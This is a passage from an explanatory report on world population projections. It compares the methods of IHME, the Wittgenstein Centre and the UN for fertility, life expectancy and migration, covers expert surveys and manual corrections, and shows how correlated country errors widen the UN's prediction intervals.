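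The IHME researchers' own comparison with the UN largely supports them on mortality, since the two forecasts differ by 2.17 billion births but only 82 million deaths between 2017 and 2100. Their answer on transparency is weaker because it does not address whether the data are right. The study's estimate of South Korea's TFR in 2017 was 1.24 (interval 1.18 to 1.30), but the country's nearly complete birth register gave 1.05. IHME's 2024 study added 147 surveys, 21 censuses and 634 country-years of registration data, which is a more useful response to this criticism than the letter was.

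Alkema's doubts about the tests of forecast accuracy also remained unresolved. Vollset and colleagues had reported smaller forecast errors for their model than for the UN's. Alkema concluded that they had not checked how well their method predicted fertility data left out of the fitting, and that the comparison might favour their method from the start.

Fertility in low-fertility countries has since moved against the forecasts of both IHME and the UN. The table compares the 2020 forecasts with recent national figures.

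| | TFR in 2017, IHME estimate | TFR in 2100, IHME forecast of 2020 | Latest reported TFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.76 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Colombia | 2.12 | 1.45 | 1.01 |
| Iran | 1.73 | 1.55 | 1.35 |
| Japan | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| South Korea | 1.24 | 1.24 | about 0.8 |

In four of these five countries, the TFR is already below the level that IHME forecast for the end of the century. Some of the shortfall may come from women postponing births, which lowers the TFR without lowering lifetime fertility. But postponement would have to be extremely rapid to explain Colombia's figures on its own. If Colombian women were still going to have 1.45 children over their lives, a TFR of 1.01 would mean that the average age at birth was rising by 0.3 years every year.

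IHME was right that fertility would fall further than the UN then assumed, but schooling and contraception cannot explain how fast it fell. Colombia's total fertility rate halved in about eight years, and neither driver can have changed nearly enough in that time to cause such a drop.

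## Expert judgement and projections by level of education

In IHME's equations, average schooling helps to determine how many children a country's women will have. The Wittgenstein Centre's projections instead include schooling as a characteristic of each person, like age or sex, and the Centre relies on panels of experts for the long-run level of national fertility.

### Counting people by age, sex and schooling

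KC and colleagues sort everyone aged 15 and over into six levels, from no education to post-secondary education, which means any formal education beyond upper secondary school. Each five-year step of the cohort-component method then has some extra parts:

1. Survivors move up one age group, and the survival rate depends on their schooling.
2. Some people between 15 and 34 also move up a level of schooling. Nobody does so later, and nobody moves down.
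3. Women have children at the birth rates of their own level.

Because people keep their schooling for life, much about adults' future levels of education is already known. Women who are 32 today and never went to school will still have no schooling when they are 62.

Fertility differs greatly by level of education in some countries. For 2020–2025, KC and colleagues put the TFR in Nigeria at 6.3 for women with no education and 3.2 for those with post-secondary education. In Finland it is 1.3 at every level. People with more schooling also tend to live longer. A 15-year-old Estonian man who goes on to post-secondary education can expect to live 15 years longer than one who stops at lower secondary school or earlier.

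For the medium scenario, the Centre assumes that each country's schools expand at the average pace of past expansions worldwide. The share of adults over 25 with at least upper secondary education then rises from 44 per cent in 2020 to 64 per cent in 2050 and 86 per cent in 2100. In Africa it rises from 26 to 73 per cent over the century.

### A falling national rate with no change in any group

A national TFR can fall as women's schooling changes, even if fertility at each level of schooling stays the same. The table illustrates this with KC and colleagues' rates for three groups in Kenya. The shares of women in each group are invented and, for simplicity, are the same at every age.

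| Schooling | TFR of the group | Share of women before schools expand | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 20% | 5% |
| Primary | 3.5 | 50% | 30% |
| Upper secondary | 2.4 | 30% | 65% |
| National TFR | | 3.39 | 2.84 |

The national rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by the shares. It is 0.20 × 4.6 + 0.50 × 3.5 + 0.30 × 2.4 = 3.39 before the schools expand and 2.84 afterwards, a fall of 16 per cent. The calculation assumes that girls who now stay in school longer will have as few children as earlier secondary-school leavers did, which is the causal claim that Liu's results only partly support.

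### The national rate comes first

In the Centre's medium scenario, KC and colleagues instead start by fixing each country's TFR for every period, using values from experts. They then adjust the rates of the six groups until the births add up to the national figure.

Suppose the experts expect a TFR of 2.5 by the time the schools in the example have expanded. The group rates give a national TFR of 2.84, so, in simplified form, the modellers multiply each rate by 2.5 ÷ 2.84, or 0.88, which lowers the three rates to 4.0, 3.1 and 2.1. If the schools had not expanded, the modellers would have cut the rates further, to 3.4, 2.6 and 1.8, to reach the same national TFR of 2.5. The number of births in the medium scenario therefore does not depend on how many women go to school.

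Schooling changes the total only in the Centre's alternative scenarios, which apply the medium scenario's group rates to a different educational mix of women. With the lowered rates and the old education shares, the country in the example would have a TFR of 3.0 instead of 2.5.

This point caused a dispute with the UN. In 2018 the Centre's founder, Wolfgang Lutz, and his colleagues wrote that the UN's figures were higher mainly because its model ignored changes in schooling, while their own assumed that girls' education would keep improving. John Wilmoth, then director of the UN Population Division, disputed both claims in a 2019 speech, *Global Population Projections*. He argued that past fertility declines, from which the UN projects, already include the effect of better schooling, and that the Centre's medium path came from expert opinion, with no explicit model of education behind it.

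Wilmoth was defending his own institution, but KC and colleagues' description of their method supports what he said about the Centre. The experts presumably considered schooling when they gave their figures, but the projection does not show how much weight they gave it.

### How the Centre asked its experts

The figures originated in a survey in 2010 and 2011, whose results Lutz, William Butz and Samir KC published in *World Population and Human Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). More than 550 experts took part, online or in one of five meetings.

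The organizers called the survey argument-based. Experts first went through a list of arguments about what might raise or lower fertility in a country they knew, judging how likely each was to hold and how strongly it would affect fertility if it did. They then estimated the country's future TFR. The procedure makes experts consider reasons they might have overlooked, and it leaves a record that others can dispute.

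Each country received few assessments. *Future fertility in low fertility countries* (Basten, Sobotka and Zeman, 2014) reports 184 assessments by just over 170 experts. Spread evenly, that would be about three for each of the 63 countries that the Centre classes as low-fertility. A smaller group of senior experts reviewed the answers, and the Centre combined them with an analysis of trends up to 2010 to set values for each country. After 2050, every country's TFR moves gradually towards 1.75, reaching it in 2200.

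The Centre has updated the projections twice, in 2018 and 2023, with new starting populations, schooling data and estimates of how fertility differs between levels of education. It has kept most of the experts' values for 2050 and 2100. In 30 of the 63 low-fertility countries, fertility had fallen so far below the expected path by 2020 that KC and colleagues dropped the values for 2030 and drew a straight line from the new, lower starting point to the old value for 2050.

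Wilmoth observed in 2019 that the Centre's medium path, unlike the UN's, had no upturn in low-fertility countries. But when a country's TFR drops well below its projected 2050 value and that value stays the same, the path has to turn upwards. For China, the Centre's experts put the TFR at 1.1 in 2022, 1.2 in 2030 and 1.4 in 2050. The UN's central value for 2054 is 1.2, so the Centre now projects higher fertility for China than the UN does. With the UN's projected number of women of childbearing age, a TFR of 1.4 instead of 1.2 would mean about a million more births a year.

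### The 2023 survey

In 2023 IIASA, the UN Population Division and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a new survey. According to the European Commission's *Global Demography Expert Survey on Drivers and Consequences of Demographic Change*, 237 people, most of them members of the main demographic associations, rated 240 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They also estimated fertility and life expectancy in 2050 and 2100, with 80 per cent intervals.

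The wording of the statements makes some answers hard to interpret. One statement is that men and women will increasingly share housework and childcare, and that this will probably raise fertility. An expert who disagrees may doubt that men will do more housework or that this would lead to more births.

*Global Demography Expert Survey on the Drivers and Consequences of Demographic Change* (Icardi, Gailey and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly all experts agreed that urbanization, falling child mortality and better education and jobs for women lower fertility where it is high. Experts agreed much less about countries where fertility is already low. The Joint Research Centre's *Why global demography is important for EU policies* attributes this to a lack of theory about what happens after the fertility decline ends. Expert judgement is therefore weakest on fertility after the decline, for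 which past data are also scarcest.

KC and colleagues report that the respondents expected fertility in high-fertility countries to fall more slowly than in the Centre's and the UN's projections. They also thought it likely that fertility in low-fertility countries would stay very low, whereas both sets of projections assume it will recover. The 2024 projections do not yet use these answers.

The two changes would have opposite effects on the world total. For example, a ten-year stall across sub-Saharan Africa combined with a long-run level of 1.33 elsewhere would leave the 2100 total almost the same, but a much larger share of the world's people would live in Africa.

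### The medium path and its rise towards the UN's figure

In the medium scenario, the world's TFR is about 1.7 at the end of the century. Births fall from 134 million a year in the early 2020s to 93 million in the late 2090s, when there are 112 million deaths a year.

Each version of the Centre's projections has been higher than the last:

| Version | Starting year | Peak | World population in 2100 (billions) |
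|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2010 | 9.4 billion in 2070 | 9.0 |
| 2018 | 2015 | 9.7 billion in 2070 | 9.3 |
| 2023 (published 2024) | 2020 | 10.13 billion in 2080 | 9.88 |

Almost all of the increase since 2013 is in Africa, whose projected population in 2100 rose from 2.62 to 3.55 billion. Changes elsewhere nearly cancelled out. For example, Pakistan's figure rose by 177 million and India's fell by the same amount.

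Part of the rise comes from the starting population. In 2020 Africa had 6 per cent more people and Asia 2 per cent more than the 2013 version had projected. If those excesses had carried through to 2100, they would have added about 0.25 billion people, a little over a quarter of the rise. The rest comes from the assumed birth and death rates. Child mortality in Africa fell faster than the experts expected, and fertility fell more slowly.

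The experts' 2050 values limit the effect of a slow start in the fertility decline. If they expected a country's TFR to fall from 4.2 in 2020 to 2.8 in 2050, but it actually starts from 4.7, the new path still ends at 2.8, so fertility is only a quarter of a child higher on average over the thirty years. If the conditions that slowed the decline before 2020 persist, the Centre's African figures will have to rise again.

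The UN has also revised its projection. Its 2019 edition projected 10.88 billion people in 2100, about 1.6 billion more than the Centre's 2018 version. The gap is now 0.3 billion, and the UN's reductions account for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Most of the remaining gap is in Africa, where the UN's medium scenario projects about 3.8 billion people in 2100.

This convergence is weak evidence that both are right, because the Centre now takes its starting population and, for most countries, its estimates of recent fertility from the UN. The two institutions also missed the same recent declines in fertility. KC and colleagues put the TFR of Colombia's best-educated women at 1.2 for 2020–2025, but the reported rate for all Colombian women in 2025 was 1.01.

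### Turning expert ranges into probabilities

The Centre attaches no probabilities to its current scenarios, but Lutz helped produce probabilistic forecasts long before the UN did. He published two in *Nature* with Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov, *Doubling of world population unlikely* (1997) and *The end of world population growth* (2001). They based their probabilities on expert opinion, arguing that they could not derive them from the past because many regions had poor data and the shift from high to low fertility happens only once.

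For each of 13 world regions, experts gave a central, a high and a low value for future fertility, life expectancy and migration. In the 1997 forecast, the range from low to high was meant to cover 90 per cent of the possibilities. Since 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, if the low, central and high values for a region's total fertility rate are 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1, the fitted normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.4 ÷ 1.645 = 0.24.

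A computer then drew a value for each region from its distribution and calculated the resulting population by the cohort-component method. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of world totals. In the 1997 forecast, one draw fixed a region's whole path, so a region that started out high stayed high. In the 2001 forecast, rates fluctuated from year to year around a path.

The 1997 paper gave a two-thirds chance that the world's population would not double in the twenty-first century. The 2001 paper projected a median population of 8.4 billion in 2100, with an 80 per cent interval from 5.6 to 12.1 billion, and gave about an 85 per cent chance that growth would end before 2100.

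The Centre's present central figure is 1.5 billion above that median but well inside the interval. The UN's 2024 summary, which the blogger endtropy quotes in *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*, gives a far narrower 95 per cent interval, from 9.0 to 11.4 billion. The 2001 forecast's 80 per cent interval is nearly three times as wide, partly because that forecast looked 25 years further ahead.

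### Strengths and faults of expert judgement

Experts can use information that is missing from fertility time series. Based on surveys of how many children people wanted and forecasts by national statistical agencies, Basten, Coleman and Gu rejected the UN's assumption that fertility in East Asia would recover. Fertility in South Korea and Taiwan has since fallen to less than half of the 2.1 children per woman that the UN assumed at the time.

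However, experts tend to be too sure of themselves. Wilmoth cited David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), which draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of forecasts by political and economic experts. About 15 per cent of the events that these experts had called impossible or nearly impossible took place. Demographers may do better, since populations change more slowly than governments. The wide interval of the 2001 forecast does not prove this, because it depended on how the three researchers combined the regions as well as on what the experts said.

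Anchoring, the habit of staying too close to an initial figure, is easier to find in the Centre's record. Its experts gave their long-run values when fertility in the Nordic countries and the United States was close to two children per woman, and those values are still in use. A forecaster who took full account of new evidence each time would be as likely to revise downwards as upwards. The Centre has revised upwards twice in a row, which suggests that it adjusts too slowly, though two revisions are too few to be sure. The UN's total for 2100 has fallen in both editions since 2019, so its model may also adjust too slowly.

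Asking more people helps less than it seems to, because demographers read the same journals and consult the same UN tables. If each expert's error has a standard deviation σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation ρ, the error of the average of n experts has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose σ is 0.3 children per woman. The average of 200 independent experts would be off by only about 0.02. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be off by about 0.21, barely less than the 0.22 for ten experts with the same correlation. An error of 0.2 is small for a forecast of fertility in 2100, but Vollset and colleagues estimate that an error of this size in populations below replacement changes the projected population by about a billion people.

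Defenders of expert panels reply that statistical models also contain judgement. The Joint Research Centre distinguishes projections that use expert opinion directly from those that use it indirectly, to design and calibrate a model. Wilmoth himself made a similar point when he defended the UN against the charge that it merely extrapolates. He said its demographers had used expert reasoning when they left out data from before modern contraception and when they chose a model in which fertility recovers. The rule that a country's fertility decline ends only after two successive rises is also a judgement, and it affects the projected total for 2100 more than most of the data do.

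The reply is correct, but the UN demographers' judgement is easier to check than the experts'. The UN applies its chosen rule to every country, and other researchers can test the model against the past, as Ciganda and colleagues did. Asking today's experts what they would have predicted in 1995 would not be a fair test, because they know how fertility has changed since.

A panel's forecasts can therefore be judged only against later data. KC and colleagues compared the Centre's 2013 projection with the UN's later estimates for 2015–2020, less than ten years after the survey. In most countries fertility had fallen less than projected, especially in sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia, but in South Korea, Jamaica and Puerto Rico it had fallen faster.

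## Life expectancy and migration

The UN also projects deaths and migration with Bayesian hierarchical models, but its analysts then change many of the results by hand. In the 2024 edition they adjusted the life expectancy model for 80 of the 237 countries and areas, and the migration model for at least 70.

### How life expectancy rises in the model

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which people would die if they lived their whole lives at one year's death rates. Raftery, Chunn and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries*, set out the method that the UN now uses. As in the fertility model, the expected change depends on the level already reached:

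next life expectancy = present life expectancy + expected gain + random term

expected gain = k / (1 + exp(−(4.4/Δ2) × (e − Δ1 − Δ2/2))) + (z − k) / (1 + exp(−(4.4/Δ4) × (e − Δ1 − Δ2 − Δ3 − Δ4/2)))

Here e is the present life expectancy, k is roughly the largest possible gain, and z is the gain that remains once life expectancy is very high. The four Δ values set the life expectancies at which gains speed up and slow down. Gains are small while hygiene and nutrition are only starting to improve, and large once vaccines and clean water save many children. They shrink again once most deaths are from heart disease and cancer, because preventing the death of an 80-year-old adds far fewer years than preventing the death of an infant.

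The table works out the formula with the UN Population Division's worldwide default values for women, converted to yearly gains.

| Women's life expectancy (years) | Expected gain per year (years) |
|---|---|
| 55 | 0.49 |
| 65 | 0.48 |
| 75 | 0.32 |
| 85 | 0.17 |
| 95 | 0.13 |

On this curve, a country where women's life expectancy is 75 today would reach about 90 by 2100. The UN calculates men's life expectancy by subtracting a projected gap between the sexes from women's. It assumes that the gap narrows once women's life expectancy passes about 75 and stays constant on average above 86, since hardly any data exist for higher levels.

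Raftery and colleagues tested the original version, which covered only men, by fitting it to data up to 1995 and forecasting the next ten years. The average error was 1.07 years, compared with 1.86 for the UN's earlier method, and the 80 per cent intervals contained 82 per cent of the outcomes. These results are reassuring about forecasts a decade ahead, but projections for rich countries in 2100 depend mostly on z, which a ten-year test can hardly check.

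### The long-run gain is a choice

The UN caps z, the long-run annual gain in life expectancy, at 0.1326 years, which produces a typical long-run gain of about 0.125 years per calendar year, or 15 months per decade. Raftery and colleagues had earlier set the cap at 1.15 years per five-year period, or 0.23 a year, because the highest male life expectancy in the world had risen almost that fast since the mid-nineteenth century.

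Castanheira, Pelletier and Ribeiro (2017), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Bayesian Framework for Projecting Life Expectancy*, compared the old cap with the lower one, which was 0.65 per five years at the time. Raising the cap shifted the projections for Japan and China considerably from 2030 onwards. The projections for India shifted somewhat less and later, and those for Guinea hardly changed. The two versions fitted past data almost equally well, with an average error of 0.49 years under the high cap and 0.51 under the low one. National life expectancies have not yet reached the levels at which z accounts for nearly all of the expected gain, so past data cannot show which cap is right.

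The evidence that progress slows at high life expectancies supports a lower value. Raftery and colleagues discuss several estimates, converted here to yearly gains:

| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year (years) |
|---|---|
| Country with the highest female life expectancy, 1960–2005 (Vallin and Meslé) | 0.23 |
| Country with the highest male life expectancy, mid-nineteenth century to 2000 (Oeppen and Vaupel) | 0.22 |
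| Raftery and colleagues' own average long-run gain for men | 0.17 |
| Low-mortality countries, counting only deaths related to ageing (Bongaarts) | 0.15 |
| UN, 2024 edition | 0.125 |

The first two figures are higher than any one country can expect, because they follow whichever country has the highest life expectancy at the time. Bongaarts found that much of the historical gain came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, which a rich country can do only once. The UN's value is below all of these estimates, so its projections already include a marked slowdown. Raising the value from 0.125 to 0.17 would add about three years to life expectancy in the leading countries by 2100.

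The UN Population Division justifies its choice with a different argument. In countries such as Sweden and Norway, the age of the oldest woman to die each year has risen by about 1.25 years per decade since around 1970, and average lifespan cannot rise faster than maximum lifespan forever. The argument is sound for the very long run but barely constrains projections for this century, because the oldest woman to die each year has lived more than 20 years longer than average. If average lifespan rose 0.1 years per year faster than the maximum, the gap would shrink by less than eight years by 2100.

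The model may underestimate future life expectancy in a few rich countries. When fitted to data up to 2023 without adjustment, it gave projections that the analysts considered too low for 24 places, including Japan and the Netherlands.

### A model for net migration

Net migration is the number of people who move into a country minus the number who leave. Earlier UN editions generally assumed that it would stay near its current level for decades. The 2024 edition is the first to give it a probability distribution in every country, using a method from Azose and Raftery (2015), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration*. The equation has the same form as the UN's phase III fertility model:

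next migration rate = μ + φ × (present rate − μ) + random term

The rate is net migrants per 1,000 inhabitants, μ is the country's long-run average, and φ, like ρ in the fertility model, is the share of the gap between the current rate and the average that remains after one step. Without the random terms, a country with a rate of 5, a μ of 1 and a φ of 0.9 per year would have a rate of 4.6 after one year and 2.4 after ten.

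Immigration and emigration must then balance in each simulated future, since every immigrant is also an emigrant. If the countries' simulated figures add up to 1 million too many immigrants in some year, the figure for a country with 4 per cent of the world's population is reduced by 40,000. The UN balances a group of 12 labour-sending and labour-receiving countries, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, separately before it balances the world.

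Azose and Raftery tested the method on data they had left out. Its average error thirty years ahead was 5.1 migrants per 1,000 inhabitants a year, compared with 7.2 for forecasts that held migration rates constant and 5.8 for those that held the number of migrants constant. Its 80 per cent intervals contained 91 per cent of outcomes five years ahead and 77 per cent thirty years ahead.

The method also allows countries to switch between gaining and losing people through migration. Between the late 1950s and the late 2000s, 46 per cent of countries switched. Denmark, for example, lost people to migration in the 1950s and has gained them since the 1960s. The new model projects that the same share of countries will switch over the next 55 years, whereas in the UN's earlier projections no country did.

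Two features of the model are harder to defend. The first is that it pulls countries' net migration rates towards zero, because countries share information through a common distribution of long-run averages whose centre is close to zero. In the 2015 version, the average net immigration rate outside the least developed countries falls from 2.64 per 1,000 in 2005–2010 to about 0.35 by 2060. Nicaragua's emigration had grown for six decades, but in the model a reversal is more likely than further growth. A long-run average near zero may be the safest guess when nothing else is known, but it implies that most of the net movement from poor to rich countries will gradually disappear, and the model doesn't include wages, wars or border policies that could explain why.

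The second problem is that the model treats past data as exact. *Deep learning four decades of human migration*, which estimates net migration independently, finds that uncertainty in sub-Saharan Africa is among the highest in the world. Nigeria's estimates are some of the least certain.

The UN Population Division calls any long-range migration assumption "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect", but adds that the errors matter little for most countries because migration is small compared with their populations.

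### Where analysts overrule the models

| What the analysts changed in 2024 | Countries or areas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy judged too high | 56 | Nigeria, Brazil, Türkiye |
| Life expectancy judged too low | 24 | Japan, Kenya, Pakistan |
| Past years used to fit the migration model | 42 | Brazil, 1962–1977 |
| Year by which migration returns to normal | 28 | Ukraine, 2026 |
| Long-run migration rate | 32 | Mexico, −0.8 per 1,000 from 2024 |
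| Upper limits on migration | 6 | United Arab Emirates, 1.135 million a year |

For life expectancy, the analysts narrow the values a country's parameters may take, using the best-performing countries in its region as a guide. Many of the 56 countries had recently reduced child deaths quickly, and the model extended that progress too far. In the 24 others, it extended a past period of stagnation.

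The choice of past years largely determines the long-run migration rate. The analysts fitted Brazil's model to 1962–1977 and Guatemala's to 1950–1964, so more recent migration does not affect these countries' long-run averages. For 17 of the 28 countries with a target year, the analysts also assumed that two-thirds of refugees would go home by then, including Ukraine's by 2026. They cite a finding that half of the world's refugees at the end of 2018 had been in exile for five years or less. That figure counts only people still in exile, so it does not show how many return within five years. They also cite a statistical study of 35 refugee crises, which is better support.

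The limits for the Gulf states prevent simulated populations from growing indefinitely. The UN also sets the long-run rate of all six at 0.5 per 1,000 from 2030, far below the past growth rates of their workforces.

Because of the pandemic, the analysts left the death rates of 2020–2023 out of the life expectancy model and assumed that every country returned to its earlier path in 2024. *Flexibly Modeling Shocks to Demographic and Health Indicators with Bayesian Shrinkage Priors* (2024) describes a statistical alternative, a model that estimates from the data when a shock occurred and how large it was. This model projected life expectancy better than the same model without shocks.

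### Do the corrections help?

The best reason to correct a model is that analysts have information it lacks. Past migration rates do not show that a war began in 2022, so an uncorrected model would project the flight from Ukraine to continue and slowly fade. Some uncorrected results are also hard to believe. In the 2015 edition, even after analysts had made adjustments for 52 countries, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for women's life expectancy in 2100 was 103.6 years in Senegal and 102.0 in Japan.

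The objection is that nobody has tested the corrected models. Raftery and colleagues and Azose and Raftery checked their intervals using the models without corrections. Once analysts have changed the projections for a third of the countries, those checks no longer show that an 80 per cent interval will contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time.

Analysts who adjust projections may also remove surprises that really happen. One aim of their adjustments to life expectancy was to stop countries that lag today from leading by 2100. But between 1950 and 2005, one country overtook the other in 34 per cent of all the pairs that Raftery and colleagues examined, while their unadjusted model gave a probability of only 24 per cent for the following 55 years. If the past is a guide, the model had too few changes of rank even before the adjustments, although moving from the bottom of the table to the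 top is much rarer than passing a neighbour.

When analysts choose a new long-run migration rate, the UN multiplies every simulated path by the same factor, which can narrow the projected range even though the change reflects doubt about the model. If the model's median for a country is −2 per 1,000, with a range from −6 to +2, and the analysts prefer −1, every path is halved and the range shrinks to between −3 and +1. For Colombia, the analysts set the rate at −0.01 from 2050, which would leave almost no spread unless the model's own median was already close to zero.

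The number of corrections is a useful measure of how well the model works. Castanheira and colleagues saw the fall in life expectancy corrections, from 52 in the 2015 edition to 14 in 2017, as a sign of improvement. By that standard, the model did worse in 2024, when there were 80. Territories with fewer than 90,000 people account for fewer than a dozen of the 80, and the switch to one-year steps in 2022 may explain some of the rest. *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes*, a review of the field, credits the UN's statistical models with reducing the need for expert judgement, but much of that judgement has returned for life expectancy and migration.

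On balance, the corrections probably improve the central path, especially in the first ten years after a war or an epidemic, but they make the probabilities less reliable. The UN could avoid most of this harm by also publishing the uncorrected results and widening a country's range whenever its analysts disagree with the model.

### What each component weighs

Mortality matters much less than fertility for the world total in 2100. With roughly 130 million births a year, one more year of life for everybody eventually adds about 130 million people. If the higher long-run gain of 0.17 added three years in every country, the world would have about 0.4 billion more people. The true effect would be smaller, since the extra years would arrive gradually and mostly in countries where people already live long. A complete halt in progress would matter more, with each eight years of projected gains lost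 worldwide lowering the total by about a billion.

Migration doesn't directly change the world total, but it has a small indirect effect because migrants are assigned the birth rates of their new country. Suppose an extra 2 million people a year moved from high-fertility to low-fertility countries, and half were women who each had one fewer child as a result. There would be 1 million fewer births a year and, counting the children those people would have had, about 100 million fewer people in 2100.

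| Assumption changed | Effect on world population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|
| Long-run fertility level outside sub-Saharan Africa, 1.33 to 1.85 | +1.5 |
| Ten-year fertility stall across sub-Saharan Africa | +0.7 |
| Long-run gain in life expectancy, 0.125 to 0.17 a year | at most +0.4 |
| 2 million more migrants a year to low-fertility countries | −0.1 |

The order can reverse for a single country or region. In 2016 Azose, Ševčíková and Raftery added uncertain migration to the UN's population projections. The University of Washington's Center for Statistics and the Social Sciences reports that this widened the ranges for Northern America and Europe by more than 70 per cent but hardly changed those for Africa, Asia and the world.

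Migration can determine whether a population grows, as it does in Germany. The country has about 84 million people, with roughly 0.7 million births and 1 million deaths a year, so without migration its population would shrink by nearly 4 per 1,000 a year. If that natural loss stays the same, the population would fall to about 80 million by 2050 with net immigration of 2 per 1,000 a year, and rise to about 88 million with 6 per 1,000. The difference between these two rates is smaller than the model's average error thirty years ahead, although that average includes many countries with more erratic migration than Germany's.

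By comparison, raising Germany's TFR by 0.1 would add about 50,000 births a year, or 0.6 per 1,000 inhabitants. Fitting the migration model only to 1950–2021 and assuming that two-thirds of refugees return home by 2026 may therefore affect Germany's projected population in 2050 more than anything in the fertility model.

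## How simulated paths become a range, and what the range leaves out

The UN's models of fertility, life expectancy and migration produce thousands of possible paths for every country. To turn these into a range for the world's population, the UN Population Division works through one simulated future at a time:

1. Draw one path of fertility, one of life expectancy and one of net migration for every country.
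2. Convert the paths into birth and death rates at each age. If a country's TFR is 1.5 in some year and age 30 accounts for 6 per cent of it, the birth rate at 30 is 0.09.
3. Run the cohort-component method for every country from 2024 to 2100.
4. Add up the countries, which gives one possible path of the world's population.
5. Repeat with new draws until there are 2,000 such paths.
6. For each year, sort the 2,000 totals. Dropping the lowest 200 and the highest 200 leaves the 80 per cent prediction interval, and dropping 50 at each end leaves the 95 per cent interval.

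The UN first released projections of this kind in July 2014, according to *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2015), which describes the conversion in step 2. A year later, the UN made these projections part of its regular edition.

Using only 2,000 paths adds little error. If the UN ran the simulation again with new random numbers, the ends of the 95 per cent interval for 2100 would typically move by about 40 million people.

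### Why the medium scenario is a separate calculation

The UN's medium scenario is a single extra run of the cohort-component method, not one of the 2,000 paths or their average. For each country and year, the run uses the mean simulated fertility rate, the mean simulated life expectancy and the median simulated migration figure.

A run with average inputs does not necessarily produce the average result, because births compound from one generation to the next. Suppose a country's long-run TFR is equally likely to be 1.2, 1.6 or 2.0. With low mortality and no migration, births after three generations are:

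| Long-run TFR | Births after three generations, as a share of today's |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19% |
| 1.6 | 44% |
| 2.0 | 86% |
| Average of the three results | 50% |

The average total fertility rate is 1.6, and a run with that value gives 44 per cent. This is the median of the three results but not their mean, because raising the rate adds more births than lowering it by the same amount removes.

The difference matters when many countries are added together. In a world of 100 such countries that vary independently, about a third would end up at each level, and total births would nearly always be close to 50 per cent of today's. Adding up the 100 central runs would give a central projection of 44 per cent, an unlikely outcome for the world even though it was the median for every country.

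Using mean rather than median fertility makes up for part of this, because it raises the central figure for high-fertility countries such as Burkina Faso. The remaining difference seems small. The UN's 95 per cent interval for 2100 runs from 9.0 to 11.4 billion people, and its midpoint, 10.2 billion, is the same as the medium scenario.

Medians also cause a problem for migration. After balancing, countries' net migration figures add up to zero in every simulated future, so their means do too. Their medians may not, so a central projection built on medians needs its own adjustment.

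### Errors that countries share

The width of the world's range depends heavily on whether countries depart from their expected paths together. If one country's fertility turns out higher than expected and another's lower, the two errors partly cancel in the total. If both are higher, they add up. For n equally large countries, each with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between any two of them:

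standard deviation of the total = σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With 100 countries and a standard deviation of 10 million people each, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between any two countries | Standard deviation of the world total (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 330 |
| 0.2 | 456 |
| 0.5 | 711 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of only 0.2, which would be hard to notice in a chart of any two countries, makes the world's range more than four times as wide. The last row shows the result of skipping step 4 and adding up all the countries' upper limits, which assumes that every country errs in the same direction by the same degree.

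The UN's traditional high and low scenarios raise or lower fertility by half a child in every country at once. Adrian Raftery, who helped develop the UN's probabilistic method, told IBTimes UK in *Chance of Global Population Stability by 2100 at 30%* that fertility might well be half a child higher in one country in one year, but this was very unlikely to happen in all countries in all years.

The formula requires the correlations between countries' forecast errors, but there are few data for estimating them. In 2012 demographers had at most 11 five-year periods for any pair of countries, and far fewer for pairs in which one country's fertility had only recently begun to fall. In *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, Fosdick and Raftery (2012) therefore predicted the correlations from three facts about each pair, rather than estimating each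 pair separately. These facts, which hardly ever change, are whether the countries share a border, whether the same power colonized them after 1945, and whether they are in the same UN region.

| | Both TFRs below 5 | At least one TFR of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Any two countries | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Added if they share a border | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Added if they had the same colonizer | 0.05 | 0.00 |
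| Added if they are in the same region | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Two neighbouring countries in the same region with TFRs below 5 have a correlation of 0.46, while Brazil and Japan have 0.11. Estimates from countries with better data are similar. Fosdick and Raftery cite a study of 18 European countries that found an average correlation of 0.33.

Correlations between countries widen a region's range more when its people are spread more evenly among its countries. In Eastern Africa, where the largest of 15 countries had 22 per cent of the women, they triple the variance of the region's TFR and so widen its range by about 70 per cent. In Eastern Asia, where China had 85 per cent of the women, they make almost no difference. A rough calculation suggests that a correlation of 0.11 between all countries widens the range of the global TFR in a single period by more than half.

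Fosdick and Raftery tested the method by fitting the fertility model to data up to 1990 and forecasting the next 20 years for 22 regions. With independent errors, the 80 per cent intervals contained 68 per cent of the outcomes. With correlated errors, they contained 75 per cent, which was still slightly too few, and the share within the 95 per cent intervals rose from 89 to 94 per cent. However, the researchers had estimated the correlations from data up to 2010, which include the test period, so a true forecast might have done less well.

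The UN uses this method for fertility. It adds no correlations for life expectancy because it judges that its model does not need them. The expert-based forecasts of 1997 and 2001 used much higher correlations, of 0.5 and 0.7, which helps explain why the 2001 range is so wide. These values came from mixing two kinds of simulation, one in which regions or countries moved in perfect step and one in which they moved independently. Fosdick and Raftery object that neither extreme is realistic.

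### What the range contains

The UN's range includes three kinds of uncertainty. Two of them are past variability, which the random terms reproduce, and doubt about the models, which is reflected in the different parameter values used in each simulated future.

The long-run fertility level probably accounts for much of the range, since raising it from 1.33 to 1.85, the two ends of the UN's interval, adds about 1.5 billion people to the 2100 total.

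Since 2022 the range has also included errors in the data on past fertility, using the method of Liu and Raftery.

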